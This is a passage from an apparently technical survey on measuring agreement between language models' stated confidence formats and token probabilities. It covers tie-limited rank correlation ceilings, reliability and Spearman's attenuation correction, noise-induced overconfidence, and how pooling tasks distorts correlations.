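| Model's mark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rank | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 77, so the shortcut formula gives $1 - 6 \times 77/336 = -0.375$. The correlation between the ranks is $-14/\sqrt{28 \times 21} = -0.577$. Marashian and colleagues report the second value, so they evidently computed this example with average ranks.

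The easy remedy is to use a statistics package's Spearman function, which normally gives tied values their average rank, and to say in the write-up how ties were handled.

### The highest correlation that ties allow

In the example with four replies of 95, 0.85 was the highest possible coefficient. The two formats never ranked a pair of questions in opposite orders, but four of the questions had the same stated confidence. When only one format has ties, the coefficient has a maximum below 1 that depends only on how many replies share each value.

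Without ties, the ranks from 1 to $n$ have a sum of squares of $(n^3 - n)/12$. A group of $t$ tied questions lowers this by $(t^3 - t)/12$. The correlation is highest when $b$ never reverses the order of $a$. Each tied group in $b$ then covers an unbroken run of ranks in $a$, and the average of that run equals the group's rank in $b$. The sum on top of the formula therefore equals the sum of squares for $b$, and what remains is the square root of the ratio between the two sums of squares:

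$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_j (t_j^3 - t_j)}{n^3 - n}} \approx \sqrt{1 - \sum_j p_j^3}$$

Here $t_j$ is the number of questions in tied group $j$ and $p_j$ is their share of all questions. The approximation holds for more than a few dozen questions. For the six-question example, the exact version gives $\sqrt{1 - 60/210} = 0.85$, as before. This ceiling is also the quantity $c$ in the formula for the shortcut's error. For tau-b, the same argument gives $\sqrt{1 - \sum_j p_j^2}$, with squares in place of cubes.

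| Share of replies with the most common value | Highest Spearman | Highest tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.14 |

These figures assume that the remaining replies all differ from one another, so real ceilings are slightly lower. Because the shares are cubed, moderate crowding lowers the ceiling on Spearman's coefficient only a little. If half of all replies share one value, the ceiling falls by only 0.06, and it drops steeply only when the share exceeds about 80%.

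An answer-or-pass choice has two values, so if the model passes on a share $p$ of the questions, the ceiling simplifies to $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. This peaks at 0.87, when the model passes on half the questions. For the abstention rates that Kumaran found in GPT-4o, 72% and 35%, the ceilings are 0.78 and 0.83. Answer-or-pass decisions therefore cannot reach a rank correlation of 0.9 with a continuous score, even if they follow it perfectly.

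When both formats have ties, there is no equally short formula for the ceiling, but it can be found by sorting each list separately from lowest to highest, pairing the values by position, and computing Spearman's coefficient on the new pairs. Sorting one of the lists from highest to lowest instead gives the lowest possible value. For example, suppose a model states confidences of 80, 90, 95, 95, 95 and 95 on six questions, and in the other format it passes on two and answers four. After sorting, the passes pair with 80 and 90 and the answers with the 95s, so the ceiling is 0.98. If the model passes on five questions and answers one, three of the passes pair with 95s, as does the answer, and the ceiling falls to 0.31.

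The lowest possible rank correlation is not always the negative of the highest. With two passes, the coefficient can range from -0.49, under the least favourable pairing, to 0.98. When both formats produce mostly values near the top of their scales, even the least favourable pairing gives only a weak negative correlation, because there are few low values to pair with the high ones.

*Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives bounds on the coefficient for counts with many zeros, which resemble a confidence format where most replies share one value. According to the paper, the coefficient may mislead unless it is interpreted against its attainable range.

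The ceiling helps to tell coarse formats from conflicting ones. A correlation of 0.38 means that two formats without ties often order questions differently, but if one format gives 95% of its replies the same value, 0.38 is the ceiling and the two never reverse the order. Readers need the raw coefficient, the ceiling and the share of the most common value, not just the coefficient divided by the ceiling. A format that ties 95% of questions can't rank those questions for a reviewer, even if it agrees perfectly with the other format on the rest.

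### How much current models crowd their numbers

Dai and Wang (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) measured how unevenly models use the confidence scale from 0 to 100. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B on 1,000 questions from MMLU (exam questions), 1,319 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model gave its answer and its confidence in the same reply. The last column applies the ceiling formula to the share of the most common value.

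| Model | Most common value | Its share | Share of top three values | Different values used | Highest Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.91 |

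The second and third most common values lower these ceilings slightly further, though GPT-5.2's stays at about 0.92 or higher. The ceilings are approximate because the shares are averages over the three datasets. Stated numbers with this many ties can still correlate highly with an untied format. If GPT-5.2's stated numbers correlated at 0.4 with its token confidence, ties in the numbers could not be the main reason for the low correlation.

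Answers tied at the same stated confidence can still differ in whether they are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest tied group was the questions where it stated 100. It got 79% of these right, and the stated number could not separate them from the ones it got wrong.

Dai and Wang then varied the scale, asking for confidence from 0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 20, 0 to 50 or 0 to 100, and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for this test. Their main measure, meta-d′ from signal detection theory, measures how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It compares the share of right answers above a confidence cutoff with the share of wrong answers above it, after converting both to z-scores (distances from the mean of a normal curve in standard deviations). A value of 0 means no separation, and higher is better.

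| Scale | Mean meta-d′ over seven models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 |

All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale, though the advantage over 0–100 was modest. GPT-5.2 rose from 1.84 to 1.92 (95% interval for the gain: 0.03 to 0.14), and Qwen3-30B rose from 1.22 to 1.34. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across scales, so better answers can't explain the gain.

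The replies also spread out more on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, 94.2% of GPT-5.2's replies on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five, compared with 61.3% on the 0–20 scale, although multiples of five make up a similar share of both scales (21 of 101 values and 5 of 21). The entropy of its replies, which measures how evenly they spread over the values, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven.

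Part of the difference in meta-d′ may come from the cutoff. Dai and Wang used cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95 after rescaling every reply to the range from 0 to 1. With a cutoff of 0.9, a reply counts as high confidence only if it is 5 on the 0–5 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, or 91 or more on the 0–100 scale. If a model often answers 90 on the 0–100 scale, those replies just miss the cutoff. The 0–20 scale still had an advantage with more random sampling, a prompt that cast the model as a forecaster, and reversed labels for the ends of the scale, although the prompt changes were tested only with GPT-5.2 on MMLU.

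Results were worse when the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence. The models' ratings still clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range, and most replies were still multiples of five. Dai and Wang suspect that models often give round numbers because such numbers are common in their training text. In the two open models they checked, multiples of five held more than 92% of the probability among the most likely next tokens when the model wrote its confidence.

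These results are about the quality of one format, not the agreement between two, but they imply that the choice of scale changes which questions are tied. This affects both the order of the questions and the range of values a rank correlation can take. Two studies that both compare "stated confidence" with token confidence may therefore report different correlations just because they used different scales.

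### Confidence words against token probability

Kumar and colleagues made rank correlation a common way to compare a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. Their models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets, and they divided the probability of the chosen option's letter by the total for all options. In a separate prompt, they presented the question, the options and the answer as the work of "a language model" and asked for one of six labels from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The second prompt included the model's own answer, so both confidences referred to the same answer.

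| Model | Lowest to highest Spearman over five datasets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | -0.04 to 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | -0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | -0.05 to 0.07 |

GPT-4's average was 0.42, the highest of the six. Its labels were mostly "very certain" and "fairly certain", so its ceiling was at most slightly above 0.87, the maximum for a format with two values. If 80% of its labels had been "very certain" and the rest "fairly certain", the ceiling would have been $\sqrt{3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.69$, and 0.42 would be about three fifths of that.

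For the two small open models, a low correlation partly reflects failure to use the format. Phi-2 sometimes listed several labels without choosing one, and Zephyr-7B explained why the answer was right without giving a label. The prompt also affected the correlation for text-davinci-003, which could follow the format. Showing the answer options along with the labels raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.26 on the ARC science questions but lowered it from 0.37 to 0.32 on QASC, another science set. Replacing the labels with a numerical scale changed the correlation by no more than 0.03 on any dataset.

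All these models are now old, so the study is better evidence about method than about current systems. But it shows that the correlation can differ greatly between models under the same procedure, so a near-zero coefficient in a small model can't be generalized to language models as a whole.

Marashian and colleagues applied the approach to translation in June 2026 and found much weaker correlations. Aya23 and Llama3-70B translated 534 test sentences per language from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. In separate prompts, the models were asked how confident they were in each word or token. Across five ways of asking, correlations of stated confidence with token probability were between -0.14 and 0.18. Asking for a number for each word gave the highest average correlations, 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B. Asking for one of six labels for each word gave averages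 of 0.05 and 0.12.

Ties probably account for little of this. All the stated numbers were multiples of 0.1, which leaves eleven possible values. For Aya23, about 81% of the numbers for words were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The prompt gave 0.2 and 0.8 as guides for low and high confidence, which may have encouraged those replies. Even if all of that 81% had been a single value, the highest possible rank correlation with untied token probabilities would be about $\sqrt{1 - 0.81^3} = 0.68$, five times the observed average.

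A better explanation is that the two formats measure different things in translation. A word can have several good translations that share the probability, so the model's chosen word may have a low probability without being doubtful. Word scores create another mismatch because every token in a word receives the same score, while the token probabilities vary. In the Russian example, the wrong verb starts with a token at 0.174 and continues with tokens at 0.930, 0.914 and 0.894, because the rest of a word is easy to predict once it has begun. The model's own marks matched the human annotation on all seven tokens, but their correlation with token probability was still -0.577.

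Although their correlations were low, word-level numbers and token probabilities were similarly weak at detecting translation errors. Both had an AUROC of 0.60 for Aya23. For Llama3-70B, the AUROC was 0.62 for word-level numbers and 0.59 for token probabilities.

### Three stated formats in five small models

Token probabilities and stated confidence can differ for many reasons. Ghosh and colleagues removed one of them by comparing only the three formats described earlier that the model itself writes out, namely the number, the label and the answer-or-pass choice. Before running the study, they pre-registered their hypotheses and criteria, which required a Spearman coefficient of at least 0.60 for every pair of formats. This would be a moderate requirement if the formats were interchangeable measures of one underlying confidence.

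The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, and the 7-billion base model without that training. Each received 500 questions from each of six sets:

- popular and obscure subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions
- SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard
- GSM8K
- easier and harder problems from MATH, a set of competition problems

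That makes $5 \times 6 \times 500 = 15{,}000$ questions per format.

| Pair of formats | Spearman | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 | 0.60 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | -0.069 | 0.60 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 | 0.60 |

All three pairs fell far short of the target. The 95% interval for the rank correlation between the number and the decision runs from -0.111 to -0.030, so the models were, if anything, slightly more likely to pass when they stated a higher number.

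Crowding could explain some of the shortfall, since 87.5% of the numbers (the 13,121 mentioned earlier) were 90 or higher. How much it matters depends on how those replies divide among the values from 90 to 100. If they were all the same number, the highest possible correlation with an untied format would be $\sqrt{1 - 0.875^3} = 0.57$, and a threshold of 0.60 would have been impossible to meet. If they split evenly between 90, 95 and 100, each value would hold 29% of all replies and the maximum would be 0.96.

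Ties are far from enough to explain the results, even in the most crowded case. As a rough guide, if ties shrank every correlation in proportion to the ceiling of 0.57, an underlying correlation of 0.60 would appear as $0.60 \times 0.57 = 0.34$, still well above the 0.126 between numbers and labels.

The labels and decisions have ties of their own, so the number's correlation with each of them has a different ceiling. For the decisions, a calculation is possible with one assumption. Assume that the models passed on 26.8% of all questions, as they did where they had stated 90 or more, and treat the numbers as simply high (87.5%) or low (12.5%). For two formats with two values each, the correlation is the share of questions that are both low and passed, minus the share expected by chance, divided by a measure of spread. At best, every question with a low number is among the passes:

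$$\frac{0.125 - 0.125 \times 0.268}{\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875 \times 0.268 \times 0.732}} = 0.62$$

At worst, none of them is, and the result is -0.23. The observed value of -0.069 is in the lower half of that range, far from what consistent replies would have produced.

The third pair, labels and decisions, is the clearest evidence because it doesn't involve the numbers. Its correlation was only 0.247, which crowding at 90 and above can't explain. This correlation has a ceiling too, which depends on how often the models used each label, and the base model used essentially two of the five, CERTAIN and NO_IDEA. Random variation in the replies and pooling different models and tasks can also change all three coefficients.

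The result is strong evidence against treating the three formats as interchangeable in these models, but much weaker evidence about larger ones. All five models belong to one family and have at most 7 billion parameters, and models of that size often have trouble using a confidence format at all, as Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B did. Kumaran's correlation of 0.51 between GPT-4o's numbers and labels is about four times the 0.126 here, but the comparison is loose because his study used different questions and ten labels instead of five. His correlation is also below 0.60. To find out whether the models in Dai and Wang's study would pass the same test, someone would need to give them all three formats on the same fixed answers and report the ties along with the correlations.

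## How noise and pooling change a correlation

The limit that ties place on a correlation can be calculated from the replies, but two other influences are harder to detect. Random variation in a model's replies lowers the correlation between two formats, and pooling questions from different tasks or models can raise or lower it substantially. A coefficient of 0.5 might come from two formats that would agree closely without the noise, or from two that don't agree at all within any single task.

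### Spearman's attenuation formula

Suppose a model states a confidence of 80 for an answer but would have stated 70 or 90 if the request had been worded slightly differently. The stated number then has a stable part, which is the average over all such wordings, and an error specific to that wording. A format's reliability is the share of its variance across questions that comes from the stable part. With a reliability of 0.6, 40% of the variance is noise.

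Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits Spearman's work of 1904 with showing how such errors lower a correlation and how to correct for them. If $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the reliabilities of the two formats, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_a R_b}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the stable parts of the two formats. It has nothing to do with whether the answers are right.

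If two formats have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the square root of their product is $\sqrt{0.42} = 0.65$. The formats would therefore correlate at 0.65 even if their stable parts correlated perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of $0.55/0.65 = 0.85$ between the stable parts.

The textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* derives the result by assuming that the errors in the two formats are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts. Such errors leave the covariance of the formats unchanged on average but increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it shrinks toward zero. The derivation is for Pearson correlation, and the formula is only approximate for Spearman's rank coefficient.

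### Estimating reliability

The ceiling from ties can be calculated from one set of replies, but estimating the ceiling from noise requires at least two, because a single reply to each prompt doesn't show how much replies vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, measured by sending the same prompt again with the same settings, from parallel-forms reliability, measured by sending prompts that have the same meaning but different wording.

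The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, which compares variation between questions with variation among replies to the same question. The table gives invented confidences for four fixed answers under two wordings of the request.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

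The question means differ from the overall mean of 0.60 by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the squares add up to 0.20. Multiplying by the two wordings and dividing by one less than the number of questions gives the mean square between questions, $B = 2 \times 0.20/3 = 0.133$. The squared distances of the eight replies from their own question's mean add up to 0.05, so the mean square within questions is $W = 0.05/4 = 0.0125$. With $K$ replies per question,

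$$R = \frac{B - W}{B + (K-1)W} = \frac{0.133 - 0.0125}{0.133 + 0.0125} = 0.83$$

This is the reliability of a single reply. Averaging $K$ replies gives a more reliable score, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more:

$$R_K = \frac{K R}{1 + (K-1)R}$$

In the earlier example, averaging five replies per format would raise the reliabilities from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.88 and 0.92, and the ceiling from 0.65 to 0.90. If the true correlation is 0.85, the observed correlation should rise from 0.55 to about 0.77. If it stays at 0.55, noise was not the reason it was low.

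A temperature of zero makes the model choose the most probable token every time, which hides the noise without removing it. Suppose a model gives the reply 95 a probability of 40% and the reply 80 a probability of 35%. At temperature zero it replies 95 on every run, so the test-retest reliability looks perfect. But a small change in the prompt's wording could make 80 more probable and change every reply to 80. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* notes that repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, because of hardware rounding and unannounced model updates.

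Li and Ni (2026) conclude in *Measured or Real?* that when scoring is deterministic, repeated measurements have to use different prompts. They scored 15 open models on multiple-choice questions by taking the most probable option letter, and varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and the number of solved examples. A single prompt was a poor measure of which questions were hard for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model.

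### How reliable stated confidence is

For strong models, a small change of wording seems to add only moderate noise. *Look It Up* (2025) used two wordings to ask for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions. The two sets of replies correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, with and without web search. A correlation between two equivalent wordings is an estimate of reliability.

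The number and the labels that Kumaran obtained from GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.51. If each had a reliability of 0.86, their correlation without noise would be $0.51/0.86 = 0.59$, so noise of that size would account for little of the disagreement.

Reliability can vary greatly between models, however. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict people's answers to survey questions ten times with the same prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.60 and 0.77 on two questions for GPT-5.4-mini, but at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are for survey answers and don't carry over to confidence. But if confidence varied as much, a true correlation of 0.8 with a noise-free format would appear as 0.62 in a model with a reliability of 0.60 and as 0.79 in one with a reliability of 0.97.

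Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested larger changes to the request. They had models answer factual questions, then asked for confidence in the answer with seven prompts:

- the probability that the answer is correct, on a scale of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% or 0 to 10
- the same request with "confidence" or "certainty" in place of "probability"
- a choice among 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", which the model either wrote out or picked by letter

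One study converted the confidence phrases to numbers with a fixed mapping and correlated the replies for every pair of prompts. Replies to the numerical prompts correlated more with each other than with the converted phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones, especially when they had to pick a phrase by letter. The two phrase prompts change the format as well as the wording, so correlations among the numerical prompts are the better estimate of a stated number's reliability.

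Xia and colleagues also report a robustness score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of a question's confidence across prompts, averaged over questions. The score was 0.913 when they varied the request for confidence and 0.986 when they varied only the instruction to answer. The average standard deviations were therefore 0.087 and 0.014, so confidence varied about six times as much when the request for confidence changed.

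The reliability of a format with a robustness of 0.913 depends on how much confidence varies from question to question. If the standard deviation across questions is 0.2, noise of 0.087 makes up $0.087^2/0.2^2 = 19\%$ of the variance, and the reliability is about 0.81. If the standard deviation is 0.1, noise makes up 76% and the reliability is about 0.24. Stated numbers that cluster near the top of the scale are closer to the second case. A model that always stated 95 would have a perfect robustness score, but its reliability would be undefined because its stated confidence would have no variance.

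The average also hides some extreme cases. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters was asked which element has the symbol Ti, with the instruction to answer worded in ten different ways. It gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence was 1 for five of the wordings and 0 for the other five.

### When the correction fails

Spearman's formula divides by an estimate, so it can give an impossible result when that estimate is near zero. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.10 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.05 and 0.20. The corrected value is $0.10/\sqrt{0.01} = 1$. If the first reliability estimate were 0.02 instead, the corrected value would be 1.58, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

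Li and Ni correlated two measures of how hard a training image is for an image classifier, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each. Each measure was averaged over two training runs. The corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1 in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also prove that the correction formula's mean squared error is infinite under broad conditions, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs.

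Capping impossible corrected correlations at 1 is a poor remedy. In a simulation with 50 units, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, capping gave a mean squared error of 0.52, against 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation. Li and Ni correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the correction small. In the same simulation, their rule left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of runs, so its error was no lower than that of the uncorrected value. With 500 units, their rule cut the error from 0.105 to 0.048.

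Shared errors cause the opposite problem, because they raise the observed correlation. If a model gives a number and a word in the same reply, an unusually confident reply is likely to raise both. When the errors correlate at $r_e$, the formula gains a second term:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_a R_b} + r_e\sqrt{(1-R_a)(1-R_b)}$$

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and $r_e = 0.3$, the second term is $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.3} = 0.10$. An observed correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a true correlation of $(0.55 - 0.10)/0.65 = 0.69$ instead of 0.85. In Li and Ni's data, errors from the same training run correlated at 0.28, so their main estimate took the two measures from different runs. The same approach for confidence would fix the answer and ask for each format in a separate request.

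Correcting a correlation also doesn't improve the confidence scores. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats several cautions from a 1996 review, including that the correction doesn't change a measure's predictive power and that corrected and uncorrected values aren't comparable. Software that acts on a single reply uses a score that still contains noise, so the uncorrected 0.55 describes what its users will experience. The corrected 0.85 helps researchers decide whether the formats measure different things.

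A very low correlation is a problem even if noise explains it, and the formula can show this without an estimate of reliability. Noise alone could lower Ghosh and colleagues' correlation between numbers and labels from the required 0.60 to 0.126 only if $\sqrt{R_a R_b}$ were $0.126/0.60 = 0.21$. If both formats were equally reliable, about four fifths of the variance in each would then be noise, which would make both formats of little use.

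### How noise can look like overconfidence

Noise can also make a perfectly calibrated model appear overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the researcher groups the data. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this effect to resolve a contradiction in research on human judgment. Researchers who analysed people's stated probabilities as a function of the objective probability found them underconfident, while those who analysed the share of correct answers as a function of the stated probability found them overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, then reproduced the pattern with a model in which only random error disturbs people's true judgments.

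In an invented example, a model answers 300 questions. Its underlying confidence is 0.5 on 100 of them, 0.7 on another 100 and 0.9 on the rest. This underlying confidence is perfectly calibrated, so 90 of the 100 answers at 0.9 are right. The model can state only these three values, and random error sometimes moves its stated confidence one step up or down.

| Underlying confidence | Stated 0.5 | Stated 0.7 | Stated 0.9 | Mean stated |
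|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0.84 |
| Share right | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.84 | |

The last column shows a cautious model, with stated confidence averaging 0.84 on the questions it gets right 90% of the time. The bottom row shows an overconfident model. When it states 0.9, it is right on $(70 \times 0.9 + 30 \times 0.7)/100 = 84\%$ of the questions, because some of those replies are 0.7s raised by error.

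The usual calibration curve groups answers by stated confidence, so noise tends to make high values look overconfident and raises ECE. In the example, ECE is 0.04, although the underlying confidence has an ECE of zero. In a more extreme simulation by Xia and colleagues, each question's chance of being answered correctly was drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and an artificial estimator returned 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The estimator's average for each question matched the chance of a correct answer, but its ECE was 0.33.

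The same effect appears when a researcher compares two formats. If the rows of the table were token confidence and the columns stated confidence, the questions with a token confidence of 0.9 would have a mean stated confidence of 0.84, and the questions with a stated confidence of 0.9 would have a mean token confidence of 0.84. Whichever format the researcher used to pick the questions would seem more confident. The overall means don't depend on this choice, and here both are 0.70.

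Overall means also help separate noise from real overconfidence. Errors that average to zero leave mean confidence equal to accuracy. Near the top of the scale, errors have more room to go down than up, so noise would lower the mean. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, 87.5% of the stated numbers were 90 or higher, so their mean was at least $0.875 \times 0.9 = 0.79$. On the 842 questions for which the researchers could compare all the confidence signals, the models were right only 28% of the time. These questions are only part of the full set, but random error can't plausibly explain a gap of that size.

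Harvey (1997) objected to random error as an explanation of overconfidence in people, because its supporters seemed to be using the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection matters less to someone who relies on the replies. As the blog post *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2015) points out, overconfidence is the real phenomenon from the individual's standpoint. In the example, 84% of the answers a user sees with a confidence of 0.9 are right, whatever the cause. The cause matters for the remedy, since averaging over several requests reduces random error but not systematic bias.

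### How pooling changes a correlation

Noise makes two confidence formats look less correlated than they are. Pooling questions from several tasks can raise the correlation, because both formats may give higher confidence on easier tasks even if they are uncorrelated within each task.

Take two tasks of equal size. Format $a$ averages 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second, and format $b$ averages 0.8 and 0.4. Within each task both formats have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of zero. The task means of $a$ lie 0.15 above and below its overall mean, and those of $b$ lie 0.20 above and below. The pooled covariance is therefore $0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.03$, all of it from the difference between the tasks. The pooled variances are $0.1^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.0325$ and $0.1^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.05$, so

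$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{0.03}{\sqrt{0.0325 \times 0.05}} = 0.74$$

The table shows that the result depends on both the task means and the correlation within tasks. The standard deviation within tasks is 0.1 in every row.

| Correlation within each task | Means of $a$ | Means of $b$ | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.74 |
| -0.5 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.62 |
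| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.8 | -0.55 |

In the second row, the two formats tend to rank each task's questions in opposite orders, yet the pooled correlation is clearly positive. The third row could describe a model whose stated confidence is about 90 on every task while its token confidence falls on the harder one. The two formats agree well within each task, but the pooled correlation doesn't show this.

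The pooled value also changes with the mix of questions. If the first task supplied 10% of the questions instead of half, the correlation in the first row would fall from 0.74 to 0.51, even though the model's behavior would be the same.

### Three studies at two levels

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models to answer factual questions and add "certain" or "uncertain". They correlated the word with token confidence. They then sorted the questions by token confidence into ten equal bins, averaged both confidences in each bin and correlated the ten pairs of averages.

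| Model and questions | Spearman, single questions | Spearman, ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT, names of parents | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT, names of children | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-Instruct, Natural Questions | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| GPT-Instruct, names of parents | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| GPT-Instruct, names of children | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Llama2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.24 | 0.75 |
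| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 0.37 | 0.81 |

ChatGPT and GPT-Instruct are two versions of GPT-3.5. ChatGPT replied "uncertain" to 21% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, so ties alone limit the single-question coefficient to 0.71. The observed coefficient is 0.22, less than a third of that limit.

Binning raises the coefficient because it removes the variation among questions with similar token confidence. A rank correlation of the ten bin averages shows whether the trend is steady but not how steep it is. Suppose the share of "certain" replies is 74% in the lowest bin and rises by one percentage point per bin to 83% in the highest. The binned correlation is 1, but the correlation between bin number and reply for single questions is 0.07, so a user would learn almost nothing about an answer's token probability from the reply.

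Binned coefficients are also imprecise. With ten points, a Spearman coefficient must exceed about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and two of the eight binned values are lower. Ni and colleagues conclude from the single-question results that the correlation is weak and that the models have trouble expressing their internal confidence in words.

Ghosh and colleagues correlated stated confidence with the score of a hidden-state probe. Pooled over models and tasks, the correlation was 0.086. When they calibrated both signals separately for each combination of model and task, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. They say the increase mostly reflects differences in difficulty between these combinations.

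Calibrating a signal within a cell moves its average to the cell's accuracy. If two uninformative formats gave every question the same score, each would return the cell's accuracy after calibration, and their pooled correlation would be 1. For formats that do vary within cells, a pooled correlation of 0.83 can occur without any agreement within cells if the variance between cells is about five times the variance within them. That ratio is plausible here because the calibrated stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy.

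The raw 0.086 isn't a clean measure of agreement within cells either. Ghosh and colleagues trained each probe to predict whether the model's sampled answers to a question would vary more than the median for that cell. The probe's scores should therefore average about one half in every cell, however hard the questions are, while average stated confidence can differ between cells. When only one format differs between cells, as in the third row of the pooling table, pooling can make the correlation weaker than it is within them.

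Zhang and colleagues compared stated scores with token-based confidence in a range of settings, each a combination of task, model and prompt. When they averaged each measure over all questions in a setting, the two averages correlated at 0.483 across settings. Across the questions within a setting, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.135 on average.

Even the correlation of 0.483 comes partly from pooling base and instruction-tuned models. The correlation across settings was 0.26 among base models and -0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models tend to score higher in both formats, so combining the groups gives a higher correlation than either group has alone.

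### Choosing the level to report

None of these coefficients is a miscalculation. They answer different questions, and a high value at one level is weak evidence about another.

| Level | What a high correlation means | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of settings | models or tasks with high average confidence in one format also have it in the other | comparing models or tasks |
| Averages of bins | average confidence in one format rises steadily with the other | describing a trend |
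| All questions pooled | the formats order this mix of questions similarly | sorting a stream with the same mix |
| Questions within one model and task | the formats order questions of one kind similarly | deciding which answers to check |

A pooled correlation can be the right choice when software receives easy and hard tasks together and must send the least certain answers to a reviewer, because it is then useful that both formats give lower confidence on the hard task. But the coefficient depends on that mix of tasks, and sorting answers by task would produce much of the same ordering without any confidence score.

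For most claims about whether two formats agree, the correlation within each task and model is the best starting point. Researchers should report each of these coefficients with the number of questions and a 95% interval, because single tasks are often small. For a Pearson correlation of 0.135, approximate intervals are:

| Questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | -0.06 to 0.32 |
| 200 | -0.00 to 0.27 |
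| 500 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 to 0.18 |

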